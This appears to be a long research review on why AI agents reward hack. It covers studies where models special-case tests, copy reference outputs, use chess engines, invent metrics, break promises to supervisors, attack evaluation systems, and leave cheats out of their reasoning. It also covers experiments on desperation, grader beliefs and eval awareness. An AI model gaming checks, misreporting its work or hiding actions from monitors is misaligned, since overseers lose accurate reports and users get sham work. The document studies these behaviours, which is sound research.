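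*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives similar results for eight recent models on 20 coding tasks. More models tended to attempt cheating on tasks at the edge of what they could solve, which the researchers identified by how much the models' scores varied. If a task is scored as pass or fail and a model passes with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when every model fails or every model passes. This measure therefore cannot separate hopeless tasks from easy ones.

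In *BAITBENCH*, cheating fell from 70.7 percent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 percent with 100,000, probably because the real pattern is easier to find with more data. But cheating showed no such drop in the customer task, where looking up averages remained an easy way to get a high score.

In *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, which seems to contradict these results. But the altered tests made honest success impossible on every task, so the original difficulty could affect how easily agents found a cheat but not how often they got stuck. In a large project, an agent may have to understand several files before even a dishonest solution passes the tests. In terms of the earlier illustration, s was always 0, and harder tasks lowered f.

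A rise in cheating on harder tasks could mean that agents cheat only when stuck, as the missing-intelligence explanation suggests, or that they take whichever route is less work. o3's copying of the log records fits only the second explanation, because o3 could do the task and still chose two steps over eight. The honest failures in *EVILGENIE* count against both explanations, because those agents had run out of honest solutions and could easily have cheated, but mostly didn't.

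### Desperation

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, suggests one reason why being stuck might lead to cheating. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back to it, and recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with each emotion. They stress that these patterns do not show that the model feels anything.

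They then gave the model coding tasks with requirements it could not meet honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used this to write a fast function that passed the tests but did not work in general. Activity in the "desperate" pattern rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

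To test whether the pattern affected behaviour, the researchers changed it artificially, a method called steering. The model cheated more when they strengthened the "desperate" pattern and less when they strengthened the "calm" one. Sometimes the extra cheating came with reasoning that looked composed and methodical, with no visible sign of desperation.

Because the tasks were impossible, a change in the model's ability to solve them honestly cannot explain these results. Steering must have changed how hard the model looked for a cheat, how willing it was to use one, or both, which supports the idea that cheating depends on more than ability. But the experiment used an already trained model on impossible tasks, so it does not show that desperation causes cheating on tasks the model could do, or that training made the model prone to cheating.

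In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn proposes that reinforcement learning could strengthen desperation in a model even if the grader never rewarded a cheat. Developers get the most from this training on tasks at the edge of a model's competence, where it usually fails on a single try but succeeds at least once in 64. If repeated failure activates desperation, desperation is probably active during much of the training, including the attempts that eventually succeed. Rewarding those attempts would reinforce the desperation along with the solution.

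1a3orn calls the proposal speculative. The proposal relies on the experiment described earlier, in which GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training on its own honest answers. But the training examples in that experiment included written thoughts about passing the tests, and the researchers did not measure desperation. A better test would train copies of a model on easier and harder tasks, with no exploits in either set, and then compare their cheating and their "desperate" activity.

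Experiments that put models under pressure offer little evidence that pressure makes them cheat more. Roth and colleagues told models that they would be replaced if they lost a game. This barely changed how often most of them cheated, and Claude and Gemini cheated less. Ozer and Nti told agents that they had failed repeatedly or might be shut down, and found no effect on cheating that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, reading about failure may not affect a model the same way as actually failing.

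The feedback in *ImpossibleBench* is closer to what Anthropic studied because the agents had actually failed. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent. But extra attempts also gave the agents more information about the tests and more chances to cheat, so desperation may not be the cause.

A reader of 1a3orn's essay objected that an intelligent system should try unusual methods when normal ones fail. On this view, the fault lies in which methods the model is willing to use. 1a3orn replied that desperation, unlike creative thinking, involves trying whatever is at hand and losing sight of the purpose of the work. Another reader pointed out that someone given an impossible assignment can often ask the client which requirements matter.

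Training may rarely reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible. 1a3orn notes that OpenAI found tests for unstated requirements in 18.8 percent of the SWE-bench tasks it audited. So even carefully made tasks can be impossible to complete as described, and a grader that only runs tests gives no credit for saying so.

Developers could add tasks that reward an agent for saying that it cannot continue, for instance because a file is missing. But an agent discovers a missing file almost immediately. If training includes few tasks that an agent can recognize as impossible only after hours of work, a model could learn to report problems early in a task but keep going regardless later on. 1a3orn has no direct evidence that companies' training tasks have this gap. Researchers could look for its effects by putting the same contradictory test into short and long tasks and comparing how often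 agents report it.

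## Tests of whether agents know the shortcut was not wanted

An agent that special-cases the date function without reporting the problem may believe that its job was to make the tests pass. If so, it misread a clear request or followed an unclear one, and neither requires a disposition to cheat. Researchers have looked for such misunderstandings by asking agents about what they did, rewording the instructions, and reading the chain of thought.

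### Asking the agent afterwards

When METR asked o3 whether its cheating matched what the user intended, o3 answered no. The boat-racing agent could not have answered such a question. o3 evidently has a concept of what users want and can apply it to its own work, at least when asked.

But asking "Is this what I wanted?" can suggest that the answer is no, and a model trained to be agreeable may go along with the suggestion. Asking o3 the same question about its honest solutions would test this. If it said that those weren't what the user wanted either, its admissions about the shortcuts would be poor evidence of what it knew.

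The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got less consistent answers from newer models in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The tasks require hacking, but AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the task's rules or went outside its scope to reach the goal. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cheating rates over 475 runs per model.

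| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The true rates may be higher, because AISI relied on another language model to find the cheating and it may have missed some.

When asked, the models did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often said it was allowed. AISI thinks this could be misunderstanding. It could also be dishonesty, since an agent that wants to look successful would also defend its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each called their actions acceptable on some occasions and unacceptable on others, so a single answer from either model is weak evidence.

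The models often searched the internet for solutions, which is easier to excuse than their other cheating because an agent might mistake it for ordinary research. They also attacked systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. An agent could hardly read a request to find a flag in a simulation as permission to do that.

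### Rewording the instructions

If agents cheat because they misunderstand the request, a clearer request should stop them. METR tried several wordings on a task where the cheating rate was 80 percent with the original instructions. The rate was 95 percent when the instructions said to use the intended methods and 70 percent when they said not to reward hack, so neither request came close to stopping the cheating. With 20 runs per wording, these differences could easily be chance, so they are not evidence that asking for intended methods makes cheating worse.

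*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a software engineer's attempt to repeat METR's findings with o3. The engineer suspected that o3 did not understand the task, which was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The resulting model had to stay close to a reference copy, and o3 could save time by copying the reference instead of training. A language-model judge classified all ten runs as cheating.

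The engineer added a sentence saying that o3 could not just copy the reference model and had to train its own, but o3 cheated as before. A much longer prompt that listed copying among the prohibited actions did not help either. When the engineer went back to the original task and added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. In the other seven, it tried plausible ways to speed up the training.

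A drop from ten in ten to three in ten is unlikely to be chance. It is also hard to explain by misunderstanding, because the warning gave o3 less information about what the user wanted than the explicit ban on copying had. But the warning added a consequence. o3 may have avoided cheating because it expected to lose its score, which would be reward-seeking. The word "cheating" may also have changed how o3 interpreted the task, since its visible reasoning sometimes referred to a scoreboard or an automatic grader. When the engineer rewrote the request as a casual message from a colleague going to lunch, o3 went back to cheating.

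### Chess and the meaning of "your own ability"

Chess tests in autumn 2026 gave the opposite result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays one game against a strong chess program. The prompt said the test would measure "your ability to play chess", and only a win earned points. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed its use of the engine in its final output.

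Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count available tools as part of its ability. So the next version linked "your own ability" to a short file that defined the phrase as what one can work out through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or forbid tools. Astra read the file at the start of all five games, never used the engine, and lost every game.

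Hoang tried 41 prompts three times each to find the smallest change that would work, then ran the five most promising ones ten more times each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Three very short definition files that mentioned reasoning reduced it to zero in 30 games combined. A file containing only "Your own knowledge" was less effective, reducing it to three games in ten. These rates come from new games, not the ones used to choose the prompts, so they are not just the result of picking the luckiest prompts.

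These results weaken the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule in the original games. They also count against the idea that it will do whatever gets the highest score, because it accepted almost certain defeat once the wording was clear. o3 kept copying the reference model after being told not to, so ambiguous wording may explain Astra's behaviour in the chess games much better than o3's.

But Astra may have understood from the original prompt that it should not use an engine. An engine's moves do not measure a player's ability, and a human chess player who used one in such a test would know it was cheating. Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves. Astra may have learned this rule from the definition, or it may have already known the rule and found it harder to ignore once it was stated. Astra did not mention the engine, which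 fits the second possibility slightly better, although it was not asked to explain how it had played.

A reader of Hoang's post objected that the result is not very reassuring in practice. An experimenter can try 41 wordings and see which one works, but someone who gives an agent real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. An agent that needs such precise instructions could do a lot of damage even if it isn't cheating.

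Researchers had already argued about a similar prompt in an earlier experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Models had to beat a strong chess engine and had access to the computer running the game. Some, including o3, won by altering the position on the board. Critics said the setup practically invited this, because Palisade gave the models the files, encouraged them to look around and told them to win, but did not mention a tournament or a test of skill. A programmer might edit the same file for a legitimate reason, such as to see how an engine plays a lost position.

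Defenders of the experiment replied that the rules of chess are well known, including to the models, and that people rarely ask for a game in which rewriting the board is fair. They also pointed out that several models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, never altered the game under the same instructions. o3 still altered it when the researchers removed the encouragement to look around. The difference between models is the better argument, because any invitation in the prompt was the same for all of them. But some models may not have thought of altering the board, and others may have read the prompt differently. Giving the same prompt to human players with programming experience would test more directly whether it was ambiguous.

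*Principled interpretability of reward hacking in closed frontier models* adapts the Palisade experiment so that models can also pay for an honest way to win. In one version, the model plays noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board against a very strong opponent. It gains 10 points for a win and loses 1 for a draw or a loss. It can buy a hint that gives the best next move. The researchers varied the hint's price and recorded whether the model bought a hint or cheated first, in 20 games at each price.

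GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly bought hints when hints cost few points, and cheated more as the price rose. At 11 points they almost never bought one, since winning with it would leave them with −1, the same as losing. If a hint costs 2 points, an honest win is worth 8 and a cheated win 10, so a model that considered both equally acceptable and equally easy should always cheat. By buying hints, the models behaved as if cheating itself had a drawback.

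The models may have been reluctant to do something they knew was wrong, but they may also have been deterred by the effort of cheating or the risk that it would fail. The prompt also leaves some doubt about whether they knew the shortcut was unwanted, because it told them to set a record and to learn the game by reading its code. The researchers make no claim about what the models were thinking.

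### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought has an advantage over an interview because the model writes it while working, before anyone has suggested that something is wrong. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72 percent of the cheating episodes by models with visible reasoning included an explicit rationale. Most of these models presented what they were doing as efficient or practical rather than as cheating.

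Some of these rationales could be sincere. One model noticed a folder of index data beside the logs and reasoned that checking it first would be quicker than scanning hundreds of megabytes. A human analyst might do the same. Another model knew that a checker would look for three accuracy figures in its report. It cited time constraints and decided that it could "generate plausible metrics". That model must have known that it had not measured the figures, whether or not it thought inventing them was acceptable.

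Roth and colleagues argue that the models in their puzzles cheated deliberately. They contrast this with a child playing the Tower of Hanoi, who may put a large disk on a small one by mistake even after hearing the rules. Some of the models stated the rules and dismissed the legitimate moves before they cheated, which is good evidence that they knew the rules. Models that cheated once also almost always cheated again. This is weaker evidence, because a model would also repeat a move if it wrongly believed the move was allowed or was acting from a learned reflex.

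AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. This is some of the most direct evidence against misunderstanding, because the model raised the question itself just before acting. But the models often wrote nothing about their cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each step, and it rarely wrote any reasoning before the cheating step.

In their multi-agent coding study, Hu and colleagues examined how prompts affect what a model writes about a cheat. All the prompts in their training experiment described the exploits, but some encouraged using them, some permitted it, and some prohibited it. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the reasoning behind each confirmed cheat revealed the exploit, and the table gives the percentage that did.

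| Model | Prompt asks for cheating | Neutral prompt | Prompt prohibits cheating | Prompt also says only misaligned AIs cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7% | 97.7% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0% | 20.3% | 4.3% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3% | 100% | 88.6% | 89.9% |

When the prompt prohibited cheating, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still cheated but never wrote about it openly, as it almost always had without the prohibition. The prohibition therefore affected the model's reasoning but did not make it comply. In its reasoning, the model sometimes presented the exploit as a safeguard. With the prompt that associated cheating with misalignment, it gave a false justification of this kind for 61.2 percent of its cheats.

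Hu and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the exploits to check whether it had forgotten what they were. It identified them as reward hacks both before and after training. But when asked what it would mean if it used one itself, it sometimes answered that this would prevent reward hacking. It gave this answer more often after training, especially about the exploit that ends the program early. They call this rationalisation, and they tested only this one model for it. So whether a model "knows" that something is a cheat can depend on whether the question is about code in general or its own code.

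A model that leaves the cheat out of its reasoning may not be concealing it. In a second experiment, the same kinds of model learned about the exploits from documents, and the prompt did not mention cheating. Gemma-3-12B, the most open about its cheats of the four models in the table, never mentioned them in this experiment. Because the prompt contained no rule against cheating, the model was not hiding a violation of one. It may have learned to write an ordinary-looking paragraph and then add the line that ends the program.

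### Cheats that look like ordinary work

Whether an agent recognises a cheat may also depend on what the cheat looks like. Hu and colleagues took agents that had not learned to cheat and showed them code written by models that had. They presented the code as a teammate's earlier solutions to other problems. One cheating model used a configuration file that made failing tests appear as passes, and the other ended the program early.

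After seeing five examples with the configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6 percent of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73.0 percent. With the program-ending exploit, the rates were 15.2 and 28.0 percent. The researchers suggest that the configuration file looks like reusable test infrastructure, while a bare command to exit has no obvious place in a solution. The agents may therefore have sometimes copied the file without understanding what it did. But GPT-5.5 almost never copied either exploit, so this mistake was not inevitable for a capable agent.

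The second exploit spread further when the examples included better justifications for it. In one experiment, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked in a chain, each using the previous agent's code as its examples. On hard problems, later agents placed the exit command inside otherwise normal code and added more persuasive comments to justify it. When the examples came from the sixth agent in the chain, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 68.9 percent of its submissions, up from 28.0 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 41.1 percent, up from 15.2 percent.

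The agents may have believed the comments and thought the command was legitimate, as the missing-intelligence explanation would suggest. Or they may have understood the command and used the comments as a justification they could repeat. The more normal-looking code around the command could also have affected the result. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could keep the code the same, change only the comments, and ask each agent what the command does.

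### Reasoning that leaves the shortcut out

Hu and colleagues note that penalising a model during training for disclosing reward hacks, in its reasoning or its final output, can lead it to obscure them (Baker et al., 2025; Hadida et al., 2026). Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone could then mistake a hack for honest work.

Such a penalty could also make a model seem to understand less than it does. Before the training, an agent fixing the date function might write that the user wants a real repair but that hard-coding the answers is quicker. Afterwards, it might write only that it is updating the function. A researcher could then conclude that the agent no longer understood the request, even though only its writing had changed.

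Some models may recognise a cheat without writing that down. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, and that Astra is much better at doing tasks, especially simple ones, without written reasoning. Deciding to copy an answer from a file is a simple step that might not need written reasoning. Failure to mention a cheat is therefore much weaker evidence of ignorance than explicit recognition is of knowledge.

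### Knowing when asked and knowing while acting

When o3 says that its cheating was not what the user wanted, it shows that it has some idea of what a real repair is, which is enough to reject the version of the missing-intelligence explanation in which the agent has none. But o3 may not have been using this knowledge when it cheated, just as people who know they have moved house sometimes still drive to the old address.

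A learned reflex could work the same way. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that much of the misbehaviour Greenblatt has catalogued looks like reflex, because the same surface behaviour persists when the context removes the reason for it. An agent with such a reflex could special-case the date function and then, when asked, correctly say that the user would be unhappy. Its answer would be sincere, but it would probably special-case the function again next time.

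Researchers could test what an agent knew at the time by stopping it just before it took a shortcut and making two copies. They would ask one copy whether the user would accept the shortcut and let the other continue. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking in closed frontier models* used a related method, restarting games from before and after each of the agent's actions to see which actions made cheating more likely. For o3, an important one was an early attempt to read the opponent's code, even though it returned only an error message. Researchers might therefore have to ask the question well before the agent cheats.

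Even this would show only that the agent had the knowledge, not that it was using it. A better test is to bring the knowledge to the agent's attention and see whether it still cheats. Hu and colleagues did something close to this with coding agents whose plans came from a model that had learned to cheat. After each attempt, they asked the agent whether its code solved the problem or bypassed the evaluator, and let it submit a revised version. Every agent cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes.

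The cheats that disappeared may have been oversights or reflexes, which a reminder can correct. The agents may also have taken the question as a warning that someone was checking. The remaining cheats are harder to explain as inattention, because the agents submitted them immediately after considering whether they were cheating. Some agents may still have believed the plan's claim that the exploit was a normal part of the solution. Asking them to explain what each part of their code did would help identify those cases.

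## Experiments that change what the agent believes about its grader

When researchers ask an agent whether its code bypasses the evaluator, they remind it what counts as cheating and also hint that someone is checking. A cleaner experiment keeps the task and the agent's abilities fixed and changes only what the agent believes will earn a high score.

Suppose one copy of the agent with the date function believes that its grader will only run the three tests, and an identical copy believes that its grader will reject special cases. If only the first copy special-cases the tests, neither inability nor a learned reflex can explain the difference, because both copies are equally good at finding the leap-year error and would share any reflex. The likely cause is that the agent adjusts its work to what it thinks the grader rewards. This design tests that disposition more directly than any other.

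But the second copy's beliefs about the user may also have changed. An agent that learns that its grader rejects special cases might reasonably infer that the user doesn't want them either, and avoid them for the user's sake. To rule this out, the experimenter has to make the grader's criteria conflict with what the user wants.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that changed what an agent believed about its grader, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so developers cannot tell the two apart from good scores.

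The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on about 9,200 synthetic documents, such as news articles, academic papers and internal memos. For one copy, half the documents describe an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to Python code written with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list. The other half describe users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then solve the same programming problems, and the researchers count how often each uses list comprehensions. Neither style is more correct, so a copy that changes styles is probably following the grader's or the users' preference.

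The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

Here R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. If the two rates were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users and near zero for a model with a fixed habit.

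For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as 0.4 and one from 89 to 99 percent as 2.5.

An earlier version of the experiment failed because it described only one party's preferences. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about fictional EU laws that required list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the laws and started using comprehensions. Giving the two parties opposite preferences blocks this inference.

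The documents describe what each party prefers, but never how AI models behave. This matters because in Anthropic's experiment with documents about a Claude that reward hacks, the model may have copied the behaviour it read about. Here the model has no example to copy, so it must decide how to respond to the grader's preference.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the party each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on short Python problems. But the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

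### Keeping a promise

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, an agent needs a file-editing tool but lacks permission to use it. To get permission, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

They tested two checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities. Neither had received safety training, and neither is the released o3. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise after reading the documents, in about 300 runs per figure.

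| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke far fewer promises in the second condition. It would have broken more if it had put the leadership's wishes first. Inability cannot explain this result, because not using a tool takes no skill and both copies came from the same model. Misunderstanding probably does not fully explain it either. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would still run its tests, and called its own plan "explicit deception" before carrying it out. The researchers chose this transcript as a striking example, so it does not show how often the model reasoned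 this way.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it more dishonest, although learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. Perhaps the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, as its training would have suggested. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they all discussed honesty and brought it to mind.

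In a second task, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators. Beliefs about the grader again had little effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

### Changes during training

If outcome-based reinforcement learning teaches models to follow their graders, the gap should grow as training continues. To test this, Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from the o3 training run and trained 36 copies of each, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

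On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps between those other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The researchers estimate that the average gap in the grader's favour almost certainly grew between the early and late checkpoints.

The gap clearly grew on short Python problems and on the promise task, but the evidence was weaker elsewhere. On a set of programming exercises where the model worked as an agent, the probability that the gap had grown was only between 60 and 81 percent, depending on the other party. When the grader disagreed with users in coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability was 17 percent, so the gap more likely shrank. The average therefore overstates the evidence for growth on tasks like repairing the date function.

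Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, both of which had learned to edit the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers had already noticed that training seemed to affect gpt-oss more strongly.

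These results suggest that learning to cheat also made the models pay more attention to what graders reward, since a model that had only learned to edit test files would have no reason to change how it builds lists. However, Yudelson and Ivanov concluded from their own experiments that cheating did not become a general disposition. Both findings could be right, because a model might adopt a style it believes the grader rewards without searching for exploits in every new task.

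### What else could explain the results

A later checkpoint might follow the grader more only because it remembers the documents better, but all four checkpoints could recall the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly. While working, however, the late checkpoint more often mentioned what it had learned. Among the responses with the longest reasoning on ten of the task sets, the share with such a mention rose from about 1 percent at the early checkpoint to 11 percent at the late one.

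To check whether better memory explained the trend, the researchers looked only at responses in which the model correctly recalled a preference and made no mistakes about the others. The average gap still grew, but this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's responses on each of those ten task sets. The result makes better memory less likely to be the full explanation but does not rule it out.

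Memory also matters because the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences in their reasoning far more often than anyone else's. In one example, the model remembered that the grader liked single quotation marks and used them, but did not mention that the leadership preferred double ones. It may not have been thinking about the leadership at all, so the example doesn't show that it knowingly overruled them. O3's admission to METR that its cheating was unwanted also doesn't show that it had this in mind when it cheated.

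However, forgetting can depend on whom a model is trying to please. The gpt-oss model trained to please OpenAI's leadership recalled the leadership's preference almost every time, but recalled a conflicting preference in EU law only 27 percent of the time. Its answers in a second run showed that in 18 percent of cases it remembered both preferences and still gave the leadership's when asked about EU law. Poor recall of what users want therefore does not always mean that a model lacks the knowledge.

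The extra training might also change the model's habits, as well as its beliefs. Redwood's gpt-oss model had learned to edit test files, but after training on the documents it did so in only 2 percent of runs, no more than the ordinary model. It still cheated in another way, passing an impossible test in 39 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent for the ordinary model. If training on the documents can weaken one habit, it may affect others that the researchers did not measure.

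Højmark and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. They also had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so if a new model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether the model was not reward-seeking or the method had failed. More capable models might detect the altered beliefs and hide their usual behaviour.

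Chance variation in the extra training seems to be a smaller problem. The researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and got final rates between 82 and 86 percent. But those runs shared most of their documents and used an earlier version of the method.

### Putting the belief in the prompt

Telling the model what the grader wants would take much less work. The software engineer who reproduced METR's results did something similar by warning o3 about disqualification. In a more controlled version, Højmark and colleagues added a note to short Python problems saying that the grader preferred one coding style and another party preferred the opposite, then swapped the preferences.

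Both the early and late o3 checkpoints moved towards the grader in nearly every version of this test. But the gap was no larger in the later checkpoint than in the earlier one, and in many comparisons it was smaller. The later checkpoint was also generally worse at following prompt instructions, which could have reduced its gap regardless of its attitude to the grader.

The researchers think the main problem is that an open conflict between a grader and a user looks like a test. One model chose the users' style because it expected a grader to reward that choice. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap. The first model was still seeking reward when it sided with the users, so its choice of style is weak evidence of its motives.

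This is a plausible reason to prefer the documents, but part of the argument is circular. The researchers distrust the prompt results partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase during training and the document method showed an increase. Someone without that expectation could take the disagreement as a reason to doubt either method. The document method has some independent support, though, because it distinguished Redwood's cheating models from the originals.

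In tests published in November 2026, a single line in the prompt said that the environment measured the model's behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

Fable 5.2's large drop is what we would expect from a reward-seeking model that had just learned that good behaviour would count towards its score. But the line may also have corrected a misunderstanding by making it clear to the model that the shortcut was unwanted. The small effect on Fable 5.1 is more consistent with a learned reflex, although that model may have ignored the line or doubted it. In either case, we cannot infer from Fable 5.2's lower rate with the line how it would behave when nobody mentions that its behaviour matters.

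A better version would compare two added lines that give the model the same information about what the user wants. One would describe a grader that checks for shortcuts, and the other a grader that uses only the final score. A reward-seeking model should cheat more with the second line, while a model that had misunderstood the user should behave well with both.

Researchers can also change a model's beliefs by editing its reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages where a model recognised that it was being evaluated, and the model then acted covertly more often. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, the model acted covertly less often. So the model behaved better partly because it thought it was being tested. The effect was incomplete, and the researchers did not fully know why.

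Højmark and colleagues cite a related experiment in which Anthropic changed a model's internal activity instead of its reasoning. When Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This suggests that the representation helped the model score well, even when it wrote nothing about a grader.

### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

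These experiments show that some models adjust to their graders, but they don't show how much everyday cheating results from this. *why do models task game* examines whether behaviour such as hard-coding tests comes from a real misaligned propensity, a crude heuristic, or a mistaken attempt to do what the user wants. In August 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist and Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, debated how much of this behaviour comes from crude heuristics.

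In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes, which stay the same when circumstances change, from the flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts to new evidence. Suppose every computer used in training had the same security flaw, and a model learned a command that exploited it. If running the command were a reflex, the model might keep doing it on a user's machine, where it always fails. A model pursuing reward would notice the failure and try something else.

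The essay's main real example is the writing style of Claude Fable 5. When a user explains that certain phrases are irritating, the model can accurately describe why they irritate this user, but it then uses them again. If it were trying to please the user, or even a grader that could see the user's reaction, it should stop. nostalgebraist thinks almost all the unwanted effects of reinforcement learning in everyday use are reflexes like this.

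nostalgebraist accepts that models also pursue reward flexibly. Breaking into Hugging Face's systems required trying one attack after another and learning from each failure, which a fixed habit could not do. The essay proposes that models do this mainly in situations that look like graded exercises, with a defined task and a score at the end. METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup, but nostalgebraist uses that model almost daily and has not noticed it cheating.

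nostalgebraist also describes an informal experiment that changes what a model believes about its grader. When Claude models could see a score after each attempt, they found solutions that raised the score but missed the point. When nostalgebraist instead gave them the scoring criteria as a guide and told them to use their own judgement, the solutions were much closer to what was wanted. This suggests that a visible score can encourage reward-seeking. But the new instructions also explained what the criteria were for, so the models may have cheated less because they understood the task better. nostalgebraist did not study the effect systematically, and presents the broader theory as a hypothesis to test.

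Schoen replied that the claim about reflexes was empirically wrong and that nostalgebraist was relying too much on personal experience. Other users, including Greenblatt, regularly see models cheat in ordinary coding work. Schoen cited the contrastive-belief study as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader rewards.

nostalgebraist answered that this was not in dispute, and that the essay itself cites the study. It was also plausible that many people see regular cheating, because the essay had only claimed that such behaviour depends on context. Schoen thought this position was more reasonable but much weaker than the essay's overall impression, and complained that its predictions were hard to pin down. Schoen also conceded that researchers' tools and concepts in this area are still very crude.

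The remaining dispute was mainly about how common each kind of behaviour is outside tests. The contrastive-belief study cannot settle this, because it used checkpoints without safety training and did not observe ordinary users. Personal experience cannot settle it either. Schoen pointed out that companies probably also use models to grade open-ended work such as software design. If so, a model that gives good design advice might still be doing what it learned graders reward.

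One of the essay's readers suggested that when a grader uses many criteria and the task looks like ordinary work, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. A reward-seeking model would then behave well in everyday use and cheat only when it could guess a simpler way to score. Another reader suggested that the difference is between long unsupervised runs and short runs with frequent checks, rather than between graded and ungraded work. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying task length and whether the task mentions a score.

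Others doubted that there is a clear line between reflexes and the pursuit of reward. With more varied training, a model might learn habits that respond to more features of its situation. For example, it might special-case some tests only when it is stuck, and others only when no reviewer is present. With enough such conditions, its behavior would be hard to distinguish from the pursuit of reward. nostalgebraist's own essay allows that the two categories may be fuzzy.

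The distinction can still be useful as a matter of degree. On the promise task, beliefs about the grader changed the early o3 checkpoint's behaviour by 16 points and the late one's by 78. The late checkpoint therefore behaved less like a model with a fixed habit and more like one pursuing reward.

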